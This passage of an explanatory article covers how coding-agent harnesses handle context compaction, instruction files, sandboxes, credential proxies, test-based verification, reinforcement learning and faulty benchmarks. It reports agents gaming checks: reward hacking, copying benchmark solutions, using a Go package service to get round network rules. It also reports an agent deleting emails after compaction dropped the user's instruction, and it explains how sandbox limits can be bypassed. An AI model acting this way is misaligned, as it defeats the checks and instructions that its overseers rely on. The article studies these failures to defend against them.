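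The opposite failure is a run that continues without making progress. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. Individual commands need time limits too. In the tests for *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four runs in pi, which has no time limit per command, hung for more than two hours in one shell call.

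How a coding agent fails tends to depend on its harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses. With both models, OpenCode typically idled until time ran out, while OpenHands tended to reach its turn limit.

### Files as memory

A file on disk takes up no context until the model reads it. An agent can therefore work with far more text than fits in its context window by reading only the parts it needs. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) describes how Claude uses `grep` to find lines in a large file and `tail` to read its end. The alternative is semantic search, which splits documents into pieces and finds those closest in meaning to a query. Anthropic considers it faster but less accurate and harder to maintain, and advises developers to start with ordinary file search.

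The agent can also write files to read later. In the invoice job, it could keep a file called `progress.md` and add a line after each step, such as "1001: marked overdue, reminder not sent". These notes become important when the context fills up.

At that point most harnesses compact the history, replacing it with a shorter version. Typically the harness prompts the model to summarise its work when the context is 90% to 95% full, then starts a new context with the standing instructions and the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model.

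Some harnesses remove old tool results first and summarise only if the context keeps growing. Fan and colleagues removed old results when the context filled 60% of the usable window and summarised at 85%, which was the cheapest of their methods for nearly every model and benchmark. When they limited the window to 32,000 tokens, 79% of SWE-bench runs without any context management overflowed and failed. Managing the context raised the success rate by 36 percentage points on average. With a 128,000-token window, the gain was under three points because most runs fitted without it.

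Progress on a task usually survives compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, forced compaction at different points in long research and programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened early and often or late and rarely. Their work was on disk, so they could read it again. GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust. It scored 0.38 on replicating research papers when the researchers compacted its context at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 when they waited until 260,000 or more.

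Instructions are easier to lose because they often exist only in the conversation. Suppose the employee's first message included "Leave Harlow Ltd out, I'm phoning them myself." The ledger and the invoices don't record this. If the summary reads "mark the four overdue invoices and email the customers", the agent will send Harlow a reminder even if it rereads the files.

Salle and colleagues measured this kind of loss in two settings. In the first, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, and the prompt contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the harness had prompted for a summary that kept the user's constraints. In the second, 44 real coding sessions, summaries omitted 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, the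 group that includes Harlow.

Losing an instruction during compaction can change what an agent does. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had been asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message that told it to continue but did not approve any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The message alone could explain some of these deletions, but they were more common when the compaction summary had dropped the instruction (28 of 75 sessions, or 37%) than when the summary had kept it (2 of 25, or 8%).

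Estimates of how often instructions disappear vary widely. In the real sessions, 81% of them survived. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% on average, but most of the models were small and the researchers had inserted a single instruction into about 100,000 tokens of often unrelated conversation. The 17% figure is probably too low for a strong model working on one coherent task. Even so, losing one instruction in five is a serious risk when the agent is about to send an email.

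An agent can keep a complete copy of the old context on disk, but models rarely read it. In more than half of the settings in which Fan and colleagues offered a tool for recovering removed results, no model called it. Keeping instructions out of the summary works better. Wang and colleagues added a step that copies the user's constraints into a separate list and attaches it to the new context, which preserved over 90% of the constraints.

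### Instruction files, skills and subagents

Instruction files do the same job, but the user writes them. They contain standing rules, are usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, and are added to the context by the harness. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose early instructions and advises developers to put lasting rules in `CLAUDE.md`, which its harness resends with every request. Some harnesses also load instruction files from subfolders when the model reads something there. According to *Harness Engineering*, Hermes scans each file for prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any.

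Many developers also use these files to describe their software to the agent, but this seems to help little. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found no general improvement in task success, while costs rose by more than 20%. Agents followed the instructions in the files, but overviews of the code didn't help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect for Claude Code or Codex in 288 runs. The agents failed because they wrote the wrong code, which a description of the project couldn't fix. Neither result is a reason to avoid using the file for a rule like the one about Harlow.

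A skill is a folder with instructions for one kind of task. Its main file, `SKILL.md`, begins with a name and a one-line description, which the agent uses to decide whether the skill is relevant. The company could write a skill for payment reminders that contains the approved wording and a script for calculating late fees.

In three configurations tested for *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people had selected raised success by 18 to 25 points, but skills that the agents had written for themselves lowered it by 8 to 12 points. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) finds that a skill helps when it supplies a procedure the agent lacks, and can do harm when its templates override the task's own instructions. Yang (2026) tested 31 public skills for web development in *Signal or Noise?* and found that a skill that works with one model may not work with another. The skills lowered performance mainly on easy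 tasks, where an agent that would have succeeded anyway has little to gain from a longer prompt.

A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts to do part of the job. It has its own context and returns only its final response. The main agent could ask a subagent to read all forty invoices and return the numbers of the late ones, which would keep the invoices out of the main agent's context. Subagents can also work in parallel.

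However, the final response is a kind of summary, so it can lose information, as compaction does. If invoice 1001 contains a note that the customer may pay in instalments, but the subagent returns only numbers, the main agent never receives the note. Similarly, a subagent with a fresh context receives the rule about Harlow only if it is in the main agent's instructions or an instruction file. Salle and colleagues leave a comparison of subagents and compaction to future work.

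### The harness as a product

Anthropic sells this harness to other developers as the Claude Agent SDK. It was called the Claude Code SDK until September 2025, when Anthropic renamed it because staff were also using the harness for research, video creation and note-taking, and because it ran almost all of the company's major agents. Anthropic reasoned that an agent with a shell and files can do most digital work, whether or not the result is software.

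The library includes a copy of Claude Code. A developer who builds an invoice agent with it gets the loop, the file and shell tools, compaction, subagents, spending limits and saved sessions. The developer adds the company's own tools and rules, and can attach hooks. These are functions that run at fixed points in the loop and can, for example, block a tool call. The model runs separately on a server, and the developer pays for the tokens. Liu and Han ran Claude Code with other companies' models, but only through a compatibility layer.

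Anthropic describes such an agent's work as a repeated cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying the work. In the invoice job, the agent searches the files, edits the ledger, then rereads the ledger to check that exactly four rows have changed. This check would catch the failed `sed` command. For an agent that writes emails, Anthropic suggests fixed rules, such as an error for an invalid address and a warning that depends on whether the user has emailed the recipient before. It also mentions having a second model judge the draft, but says this is generally not very robust.

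The rest of the library can be worth having even if a strong model repairs software about as well with a bare shell. The comparisons ran each attempt in a disposable container and scored only the final code, not the ability to resume an interrupted session, keep to a budget or stop an email before it goes out. A company that lets an agent write to its customers needs all three.

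## Sandboxes and what they contain

A command that an agent runs normally has the same permissions as the person who started the agent. If the harness runs a script to mark the four invoices in `ledger.csv`, that script could also delete the employee's other files, read saved passwords or upload the invoices to a stranger's server. This could happen because the model writes a wrong path in a delete command or follows an instruction hidden in one of the invoices. A sandbox sets limits in advance on what the code can do, and those limits apply whatever code the model writes.

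### Four kinds of boundary

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The kernel checks each request before carrying it out. A sandbox can add rules to these checks or put a second kernel between the program and the real machine.

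The lightest sandboxes restrict one process and everything it starts. On a Mac, the built-in Seatbelt framework makes the kernel refuse any file or network operation that a policy forbids. On Linux, the program bubblewrap starts the process in namespaces, which give it a restricted view of the files and the network. The code still runs directly on the user's computer, with the software already installed there. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveys the market and lists the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among those that rely on the operating system or a language runtime, without a separate kernel.

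A container also uses namespaces, but it has its own files, which come from an image. An image is a package that holds an operating system's programs and libraries, plus whatever else the job needs. An agent can install or delete software inside the container without changing the user's computer. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all.

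gVisor, a program from Google, reduces this risk by running a substitute kernel as an ordinary process. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, describe how this process, the Sentry, intercepts every system call and simulates the way Linux handles memory, files, networks and signals. The agent's code runs as it would on Linux but has much less contact with the real kernel. The interception takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds to open a network connection and an overhead of 20% to 40% when reading files from start to end. The model itself takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so most agents hardly slow down. Building a large program, which makes a great many system calls, would suffer more.

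Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine, or microVM. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that each virtual machine has its own guest kernel and that features of the processor isolate it from the others. Code that takes control of the guest kernel must still break through the program that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker keeps that program simple by simulating only a network card, a disk and a keyboard with one button, according to Amazon. This leaves fewer places for bugs and lets Firecracker start in under 125 milliseconds on one of Amazon's servers.

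Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give approximate start-up times for all four kinds of sandbox. They measured only Docker, the best-known container software, and their own sandbox, so the other figures are rough.

| Boundary | Kernel that handles the code's requests | Start-up time | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on one process (bubblewrap) | The computer's own | 30 ms | An agent on a developer's computer |
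| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The computer's own, shared by all containers | 300 ms | Software repair and general tool use |
| gVisor | A simulated kernel | 200 ms | Model-written code on shared servers |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | A separate guest kernel | 100 ms | Cloud services that run code for many customers |

In this table, microVMs provide the strongest boundary and start faster than containers. But Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that on the platform where DeepSeek trains its models, microVMs start more slowly than containers and use more memory. The two sources probably measure different things. Amazon's figure covers starting a minimal kernel, while a usable sandbox also needs its files and software. Start-up time matters most to an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock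 for such agents. It applies rules to one process and adds about 5 milliseconds. They still recommend a microVM when a machine serves several customers and some may be hostile.

A company can also combine boundaries. DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks, Firecracker for security exercises and full virtual machines for Android. It runs the containers inside virtual machines, so a second boundary separates them from the physical server. Any of these boundaries can fail, because each depends on software that may contain bugs.

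### One command through Claude Code's sandbox

Suppose one of the four unpaid invoices is in euros, and the agent needs an exchange rate to write the reminder. Running in Claude Code, the model outputs this command:

```
curl -o rates.csv rates.example.com/2026-12-01.csv
```

The program `curl` downloads a file, and `-o` saves it under the given name. The sandbox is off by default, so the employee must have turned it on. Claude Code then starts `curl` inside bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on a Mac.

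According to Anthropic, the command can write to the current folder and everything below it, to a temporary folder, and to any folders the user has added. The operating system therefore lets it save `rates.csv` in the current folder, but would refuse to save the same file in the employee's home folder. The command also cannot write to some files in the current folder, including Claude Code's settings, its list of MCP servers and the shell's start-up files. A command that could edit those files could add a program that Claude Code later runs outside the sandbox. The command can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks them.

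The command has no direct route to the network. Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox to forward network traffic, and puts the proxy's address in environment variables that `curl` reads. `curl` sends its request to the proxy, which checks `rates.example.com` against the user's lists of allowed and denied domains. A program that doesn't use these variables, as is the case with most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed domain.

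The list of allowed domains starts empty, so `curl` waits while Claude Code shows the employee a prompt. If the employee agrees, the proxy allows the domain for the rest of the session, or permanently if the employee prefers. In auto mode, a second model reviews the domain instead. A company can also replace the prompt with an automatic refusal. Even after approval, the proxy looks up the domain and refuses to connect if it resolves only to local addresses, such as that of a service on the employee's own computer.

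When the sandbox blocks a connection, the tool result includes the domain, and the model may request to run the command again without the sandbox. In the ordinary modes, the user has to approve this unless an earlier rule covers the command. For example, a rule that approves `curl` commands also applies to the retry, so `curl` would run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users can turn off these unsandboxed retries in the settings.

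The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools and any MCP servers on the computer run outside it, so these limits don't apply to `send_email` if it comes from such a server. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient for unattended sessions and recommends running Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that wraps the entire process.

Because the operating system enforces the limits, Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without a permission prompt for each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in internal use. It doesn't give the number of users or the kinds of task, so the reduction could differ elsewhere. Fewer prompts may also improve safety, since people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

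Many users don't run their agents in a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users did. He recruited respondents through his own contacts, a startup community and his university, and treats the result as anecdotal.

### Why file and network limits need each other

If a sandbox restricts only where code can write, a malicious script could still read an employee's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and send it to an attacker without changing any files.

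If the sandbox restricts only the network, the script can't send the key, but it can add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs whenever the employee opens a new terminal. When the employee next opens one, the line runs outside the sandbox and sends the key. Claude Code lets users switch off the file limits and keep the network limits, but Anthropic warns that a command could then edit the settings and widen its own access.

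An exception to one limit can weaken the other in the same way. If the employee allows `github.com` so that the agent can download code, a script can also upload the invoices to someone else's GitHub account. Claude Code's proxy checks only the domain and, by default, doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't tell the upload from a download.

Sandlock offers finer control. Its rules can permit downloads from a particular path and refuse uploads, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic. Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different rights. For the invoices, one stage could fetch the exchange rates with network access but no access to the folder. The next could read the invoices and calculate the amounts without network access. Neither stage then has both the invoices and the network access a script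 would need to leak them. The developer still has to choose the stages well, because Sandlock enforces the separation but doesn't check the data that passes between them.

### Running thousands of sandboxes

An agent on a laptop can use the software already installed there, but a company that trains or tests agents has to create thousands of separate environments, each with the right software. Each software repair task usually has its own image, which contains one version of a project and the libraries that version needs.

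These images can take up to 6 TB of storage for thousands of tasks, according to *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified take 257 GB. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues instead gave every task the same image of about 1.1 GB, which contained Python and some scientific libraries, and let the model install anything else it needed. 512 of these sandboxes needed only about 100 GB of memory, or 5% of the memory of one large server.

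The storage comparison favours the shared image because its main tasks were maths and science questions, instruction-following exercises and long documents, which rarely depend on an old version of a particular project. Installing software during a task also uses up turns. In one chemistry task, the model installed a package that failed to load because of a version conflict, then a Java runtime, then a program that converts chemical names. It obtained its first molecular structure on turn 18. These installations required network access, which a strict sandbox would have blocked.

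Loading software usually takes much longer than setting up the boundary, so the choice between a container and a microVM makes comparatively little difference to start-up time. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container whose image was not yet on the server took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the task's packages. With a large shared image already in place, importing a single precompiled package still took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a saved copy of memory with the package already loaded took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

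Preparing the right packages in advance is difficult because an agent decides each step only after seeing the result of the last one. In 31% of the 6,833 sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Their system therefore keeps a small set of saved environments with different packages, chooses the one that should start fastest for each script, and loads any missing packages. With the same amount of storage, it started 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods.

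One unit of DeepSeek's platform creates about three million sandboxes a day and runs up to 380,000 at once. In a single week, the images and project files in use took up more than 130 TB. Keeping copies on each server helps little, because most images serve only a few sandboxes in a task. Sandboxes read only 4% to 13% of the data in the images that Huang and colleagues sampled, so DeepSeek starts a sandbox immediately and fetches each part of the image when the code first reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than an hour when each server downloaded complete images first.

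DeepSeek stores the operating system, the project and the agent's tools as separate layers, so when a tool changes, DeepSeek rebuilds one layer instead of every image that contains the tool.

Sandboxes spend much of their time idle while the model produces its next output. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use at most 5% of the processor capacity they request, so many can share a server. Fewer microVMs than containers fit on a server because microVMs are more strongly isolated. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, though neither number is a fixed limit.

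Smaller operators can keep a pool of sandboxes running before anyone needs them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes such pools for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many servers. It also advises giving each session a fresh sandbox and deleting it afterwards, because a reused sandbox can carry data or malicious changes from one user to the next.

### Valid credentials and allowed routes

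A sandbox limits what code can reach, but not how the code uses it. Suppose a company's mail server is on the list of allowed domains and the sandbox contains the password. A faulty script could email all forty customers instead of the intended four without breaking any file or network limit, and the server would accept the login because it is valid.

Network access that seems harmless can be used for other purposes. DeepSeek sets network rules for each task, such as allowing Python packages but not JavaScript ones. Some of its agents used a package service for the Go programming language to fetch code from GitHub while looking for a finished version of the program they were supposed to write.

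Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the password itself out of the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how its sandboxes do this for the keys that agents use to log in to online services:

1. The real key stays on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox. The sandbox contains only a placeholder.
2. The agent's code sends its request with the placeholder.
3. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether it matches a known service.
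4. If so, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

The code can use the service but never holds the key, so it can't print the key in a log or send it to an attacker. *Tracekit Box* adds checks. Its proxy inserts the key only for exact hosts and only in one field, blocks the key and the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it reads, and removes the key from responses.

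Claude Code offers a similar option, with some restrictions. The proxy has to decrypt requests before it can replace placeholders in them, and Anthropic still calls that feature experimental. Replacement is harder for some services, such as Amazon's cloud, where each request carries a signature that the sender calculates from the request and a secret key. A signature made with a placeholder is wrong, so the proxy has to calculate a new one, which it can't do for certain kinds of request.

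Hiding a key prevents theft, but the code can still misuse the key while the sandbox runs. If the proxy checks only the destination, it adds the real key to the forty wrong emails as well as the four right ones. To prevent this, the proxy must also check the request itself. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandboxed code has only a limited credential for git, the program that tracks changes to software. A proxy outside the sandbox verifies this credential, checks details such as whether the change goes to the permitted branch, and only then adds the real GitHub token.

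The `send_reminder` tool could protect the mail server in the same way if it ran outside the sandbox and held the mail password. A script in the sandbox could still request a reminder for the wrong invoice, but it wouldn't have the password it would need to bypass the tool's rules.

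## Checking work by running it

A sandbox lets an agent run unfinished code at little risk, and coding agents find their own mistakes mainly by running code. A model that only rereads its code may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. An error message or a failed test comes from another program, so it gives the model outside evidence about the code.

Suppose the company adds a late fee to its reminders: 2% of the invoice for every full 30 days that the payment is late. Invoice 1001 was due on 30 October, which makes it 32 days late on 1 December. If the invoice is for $1,000, the fee should be $20. The company's accountant has written a test for this case:

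```python
def test_one_full_month():
    assert late_fee(1000, 32) == 20
```

The agent writes `late_fee` and runs the test with pytest, a widely used test program for Python. It needs three attempts:

| Line in the function | Text that pytest prints | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| `return amount * 0.02 * days_late / 30` | `assert 21.333333333333332 == 20` | 1 |
| `return amount * 0.02 * days_late // 30` | `assert 21.0 == 20` | 1 |
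| `return amount * 0.02 * (days_late // 30)` | `1 passed` | 0 |

Plain division charges for the two extra days. The operator `//` rounds down, but Python works from left to right, so without brackets `//` rounds the fee instead of the number of months. The model could easily have missed this when rereading the line, but the test revealed it immediately.

The agent can repeat this test freely because, unlike a call to `send_email`, it has no side effects.

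Evidence helps only if the model acts on it. *T1* (2026) compares a terminal agent before and after training on test results. One task was to build an old graphics program whose usual download site no longer had the file. Before training, the model kept retrying that site, adding an error page to its context each time, though its closing report identified the problem and the remedy. After training, it switched to another site and passed the tests in 65 turns.

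### What a passing test establishes

The accountant's test covers only one case. A model could pass it by keeping the wrong formula and adding `if days_late == 32: return 20`. A hidden test for 75 days, which the model cannot read while it works, would catch this because the fee should be $40 and the wrong formula returns $50.

| Result | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
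| The code ran | Python could execute it on this input | The fee, as in the first attempt above |
| It passed the visible tests | The fee is right in the cases the model could read | Every other case |
| It passed hidden tests | The fee is also right in some cases the model couldn't read | Cases and rules that nobody tested |
| It does what the user wanted | The work is useful as it stands | |

No test of `late_fee` can establish whether the reminder should charge a fee. The employee asked for a reminder, and the company might not want to include a fee in the first one.

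SWE-bench grades solutions with two kinds of hidden tests, and a solution must pass both (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). One kind fails on the original software and passes once the problem is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it detects damage to the rest of the software.

Many solutions that pass the tests still aren't good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 contributions.

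METR accounted for maintainers sometimes disagreeing with themselves or each other. But the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after a review, so the rejection rate for current agents could be lower. The study is better evidence that test results overstate usefulness than of how much they overstate it. A company that judges an agent by its code tests alone may also overestimate how well it will handle business tasks.

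### Training on test results

Developers also use test results to train models through reinforcement learning. A training task consists of an environment, such as a sandbox containing broken software, and a verifier, which is a program that decides whether the result is correct. The model attempts the task many times. Each pass or fail becomes a reward, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. This method also works outside programming if a program can check the result.

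Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rufus-Air* how they trained a model at Amazon from the open model GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Their coding tasks came from three public collections. One contains generated terminal tasks, such as managing log files. Another, *SETA* (2026), builds tasks from sources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions. The third takes repairs from real projects on GitHub.

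The model has one tool, a shell. When an attempt ends, the harness copies the tests into the sandbox and runs them. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Training then compares attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, attempt *i* has the advantage

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = *r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward of the group. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The method that Chang and colleagues used for coding, GRPO, also divides by the spread of the rewards. If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore removed tasks that the model solved reliably or never, which left about 4,000.

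Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The sandbox may not start, the connection may drop, or the verifier may time out. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times. Two attempts pass, four fail the tests, and the verifier times out on the other two.

| Treatment of the timeouts | Average reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failed test | Advantage of a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
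| Count them as failures | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Remove them | 0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 | None |

If the timeouts count as failures, training discourages the actions in those two attempts, although both solutions may have been correct. The false zeros also lower the average, which distorts the advantages of the other six attempts. The harm is greatest when every other attempt passes. With seven passes and one timeout, every advantage should be zero, but counting the timeout as a failure gives that attempt an advantage of −0.875.

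Chang and colleagues label these attempts separately and remove them before calculating the average. A possible drawback is that a solution so slow that the verifier times out would also go unpenalized. Recording why each attempt ended makes it easier to separate the causes. *SETA* logs, for example, whether the model finished, a step timed out, or the model produced three unreadable tool calls in a row.

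Retries need care because running a command twice could add the same line to a file twice. Rufus-Air's harness retries a command only if the failure proves that the command never started. Otherwise, the harness returns an error to the model, which chooses what to do next.

The coding stage raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.6% to 67.8%, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 38.8% to 40.2%. After two more stages of training for other purposes, the SWE-bench score was back at 65.6% and the Terminal-Bench score had risen to 42.7%. The results show that the method runs at scale, but they are weak evidence of how much it can teach a model, because the changes are small and the researchers stopped training when their computing budget ran out, rather than when the model stopped improving.

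Each reward is a single pass or fail, and producing it takes a sandbox, tens to hundreds of tool calls and a test run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failed attempt to train an agent on SWE-bench and attributes the failure partly to the difficulty of this setup.

### Tests that reject right answers or accept wrong ones

A faulty verifier can distort both training and benchmark scores. In 2026, audits found serious faults in many of the tests that developers use to compare coding agents.

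OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

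One problem asks for a change to how a program draws diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name. A solution that makes the change but names the function differently fails with an import error.

OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set of 500.

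OpenAI then advised developers to use a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the advice to use it. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. Another audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This estimate may be lower because the audit didn't count tests that are too easy to pass.

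Some tests check too little of the requested feature, so they accept incomplete solutions. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but the agents did in only 4.1%. It is probably harder to notice than overly strict testing, because nobody has a reason to investigate a wrong solution that passes.

Terminal-Bench had similar problems. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and some tasks had more than one. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the tests and the instructions disagreed. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the task was released. In 29%, there were problems with the environment, such as too little memory.

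The repaired version, 2.1, raised some scores considerably. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The ranking of 19 agents changed little, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions and no agent moving more than three places. Five tasks whose faulty tests had often rejected correct solutions accounted for about 63% of the change on the repaired tasks.

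The repairs didn't fix every problem. In one task in version 2.1, the model has to write a file that works as both Python and C. The prompt's example compiles the file, which creates a second file in the folder, but the verifier requires the folder to contain only the original. *T1* passed because it deleted the extra file, while the model it started from wrote an equally correct solution but failed because it left the extra file in place.

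Agents now do much of the searching for faults in tasks. Buchanan and colleagues had agents examine each task alongside earlier attempts and users' complaints. The agents flagged 71% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, but only 57% of the flagged tasks needed repair, so people still had to review the results. Rerunning a known correct solution takes less effort and reliably reveals when an outside change has broken a task.

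*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for software with mathematical proofs of correctness, lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that no program could meet a task's requirements. *Vero* used these proofs to fix tasks that would otherwise have counted against the agents.

### Satisfying the test instead of the task

A model can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the verifier, which researchers call reward hacking. When Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air to search the web, they at first gave it a small bonus for putting its answer in a box. The model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. They then removed the bonus and gave a positive reward only if the model had made at least two successful tool calls. The model could still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, so they also inspected its attempts for this behavior.

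Agents have copied solutions to benchmark tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that the agent ForgeCode downloaded solutions from the internet in several attempts and copied them into its `AGENTS.md` file. One company also broke the rules by storing encrypted solutions inside its agent, and another by giving its agent the tests, which it said was an accident. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. These reports describe individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

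A model may also have seen a solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix for at least one SWE-bench Verified problem almost word for word. In another problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. This is hard to call cheating, since the model was only using what it knew, but its success is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar project.

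Terminal-Bench has added several defences against cheating. Its organisers now use another model to review every passing attempt on the leaderboard, and they set the score to zero if the agent exploited a loophole. Since version 3.0, the tests run in a separate container, so the agent cannot tamper with them. Before accepting a task, reviewers run an agent that tries to cheat on it. Agents can still use the internet, but their prompts tell them not to look for solutions there, an instruction that Terminal-Bench calls "surprisingly effective".

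### Memory, time limits and chance

An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs its code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended limits, and the most generous had no limits.

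Without resource limits, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strict setting. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of attempts, but this doesn't account for the whole gain. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% while the success rate hardly changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limits, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use methods it couldn't use before.

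In one task that requires a statistical model, some agents first install several large Python packages. Under a strict memory limit, this exhausts the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore determines which approach succeeds. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

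Time limits can affect how well an agent scores on a benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, though each harness ran a different set of models. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Some of the large differences between harnesses in earlier comparisons may therefore reflect speed.

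An agent's benchmark score can vary between runs even when the model and settings stay the same. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. Scores based on one attempt per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Rufus-Air's gain of 2.2 points on the same benchmark is at the bottom of that range, although Chang and colleagues average four attempts on most benchmarks, which reduces the noise. Anthropic advises scepticism about any gap of less than 3 points unless the developers have documented and matched their settings.

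### Where the two benchmarks stand

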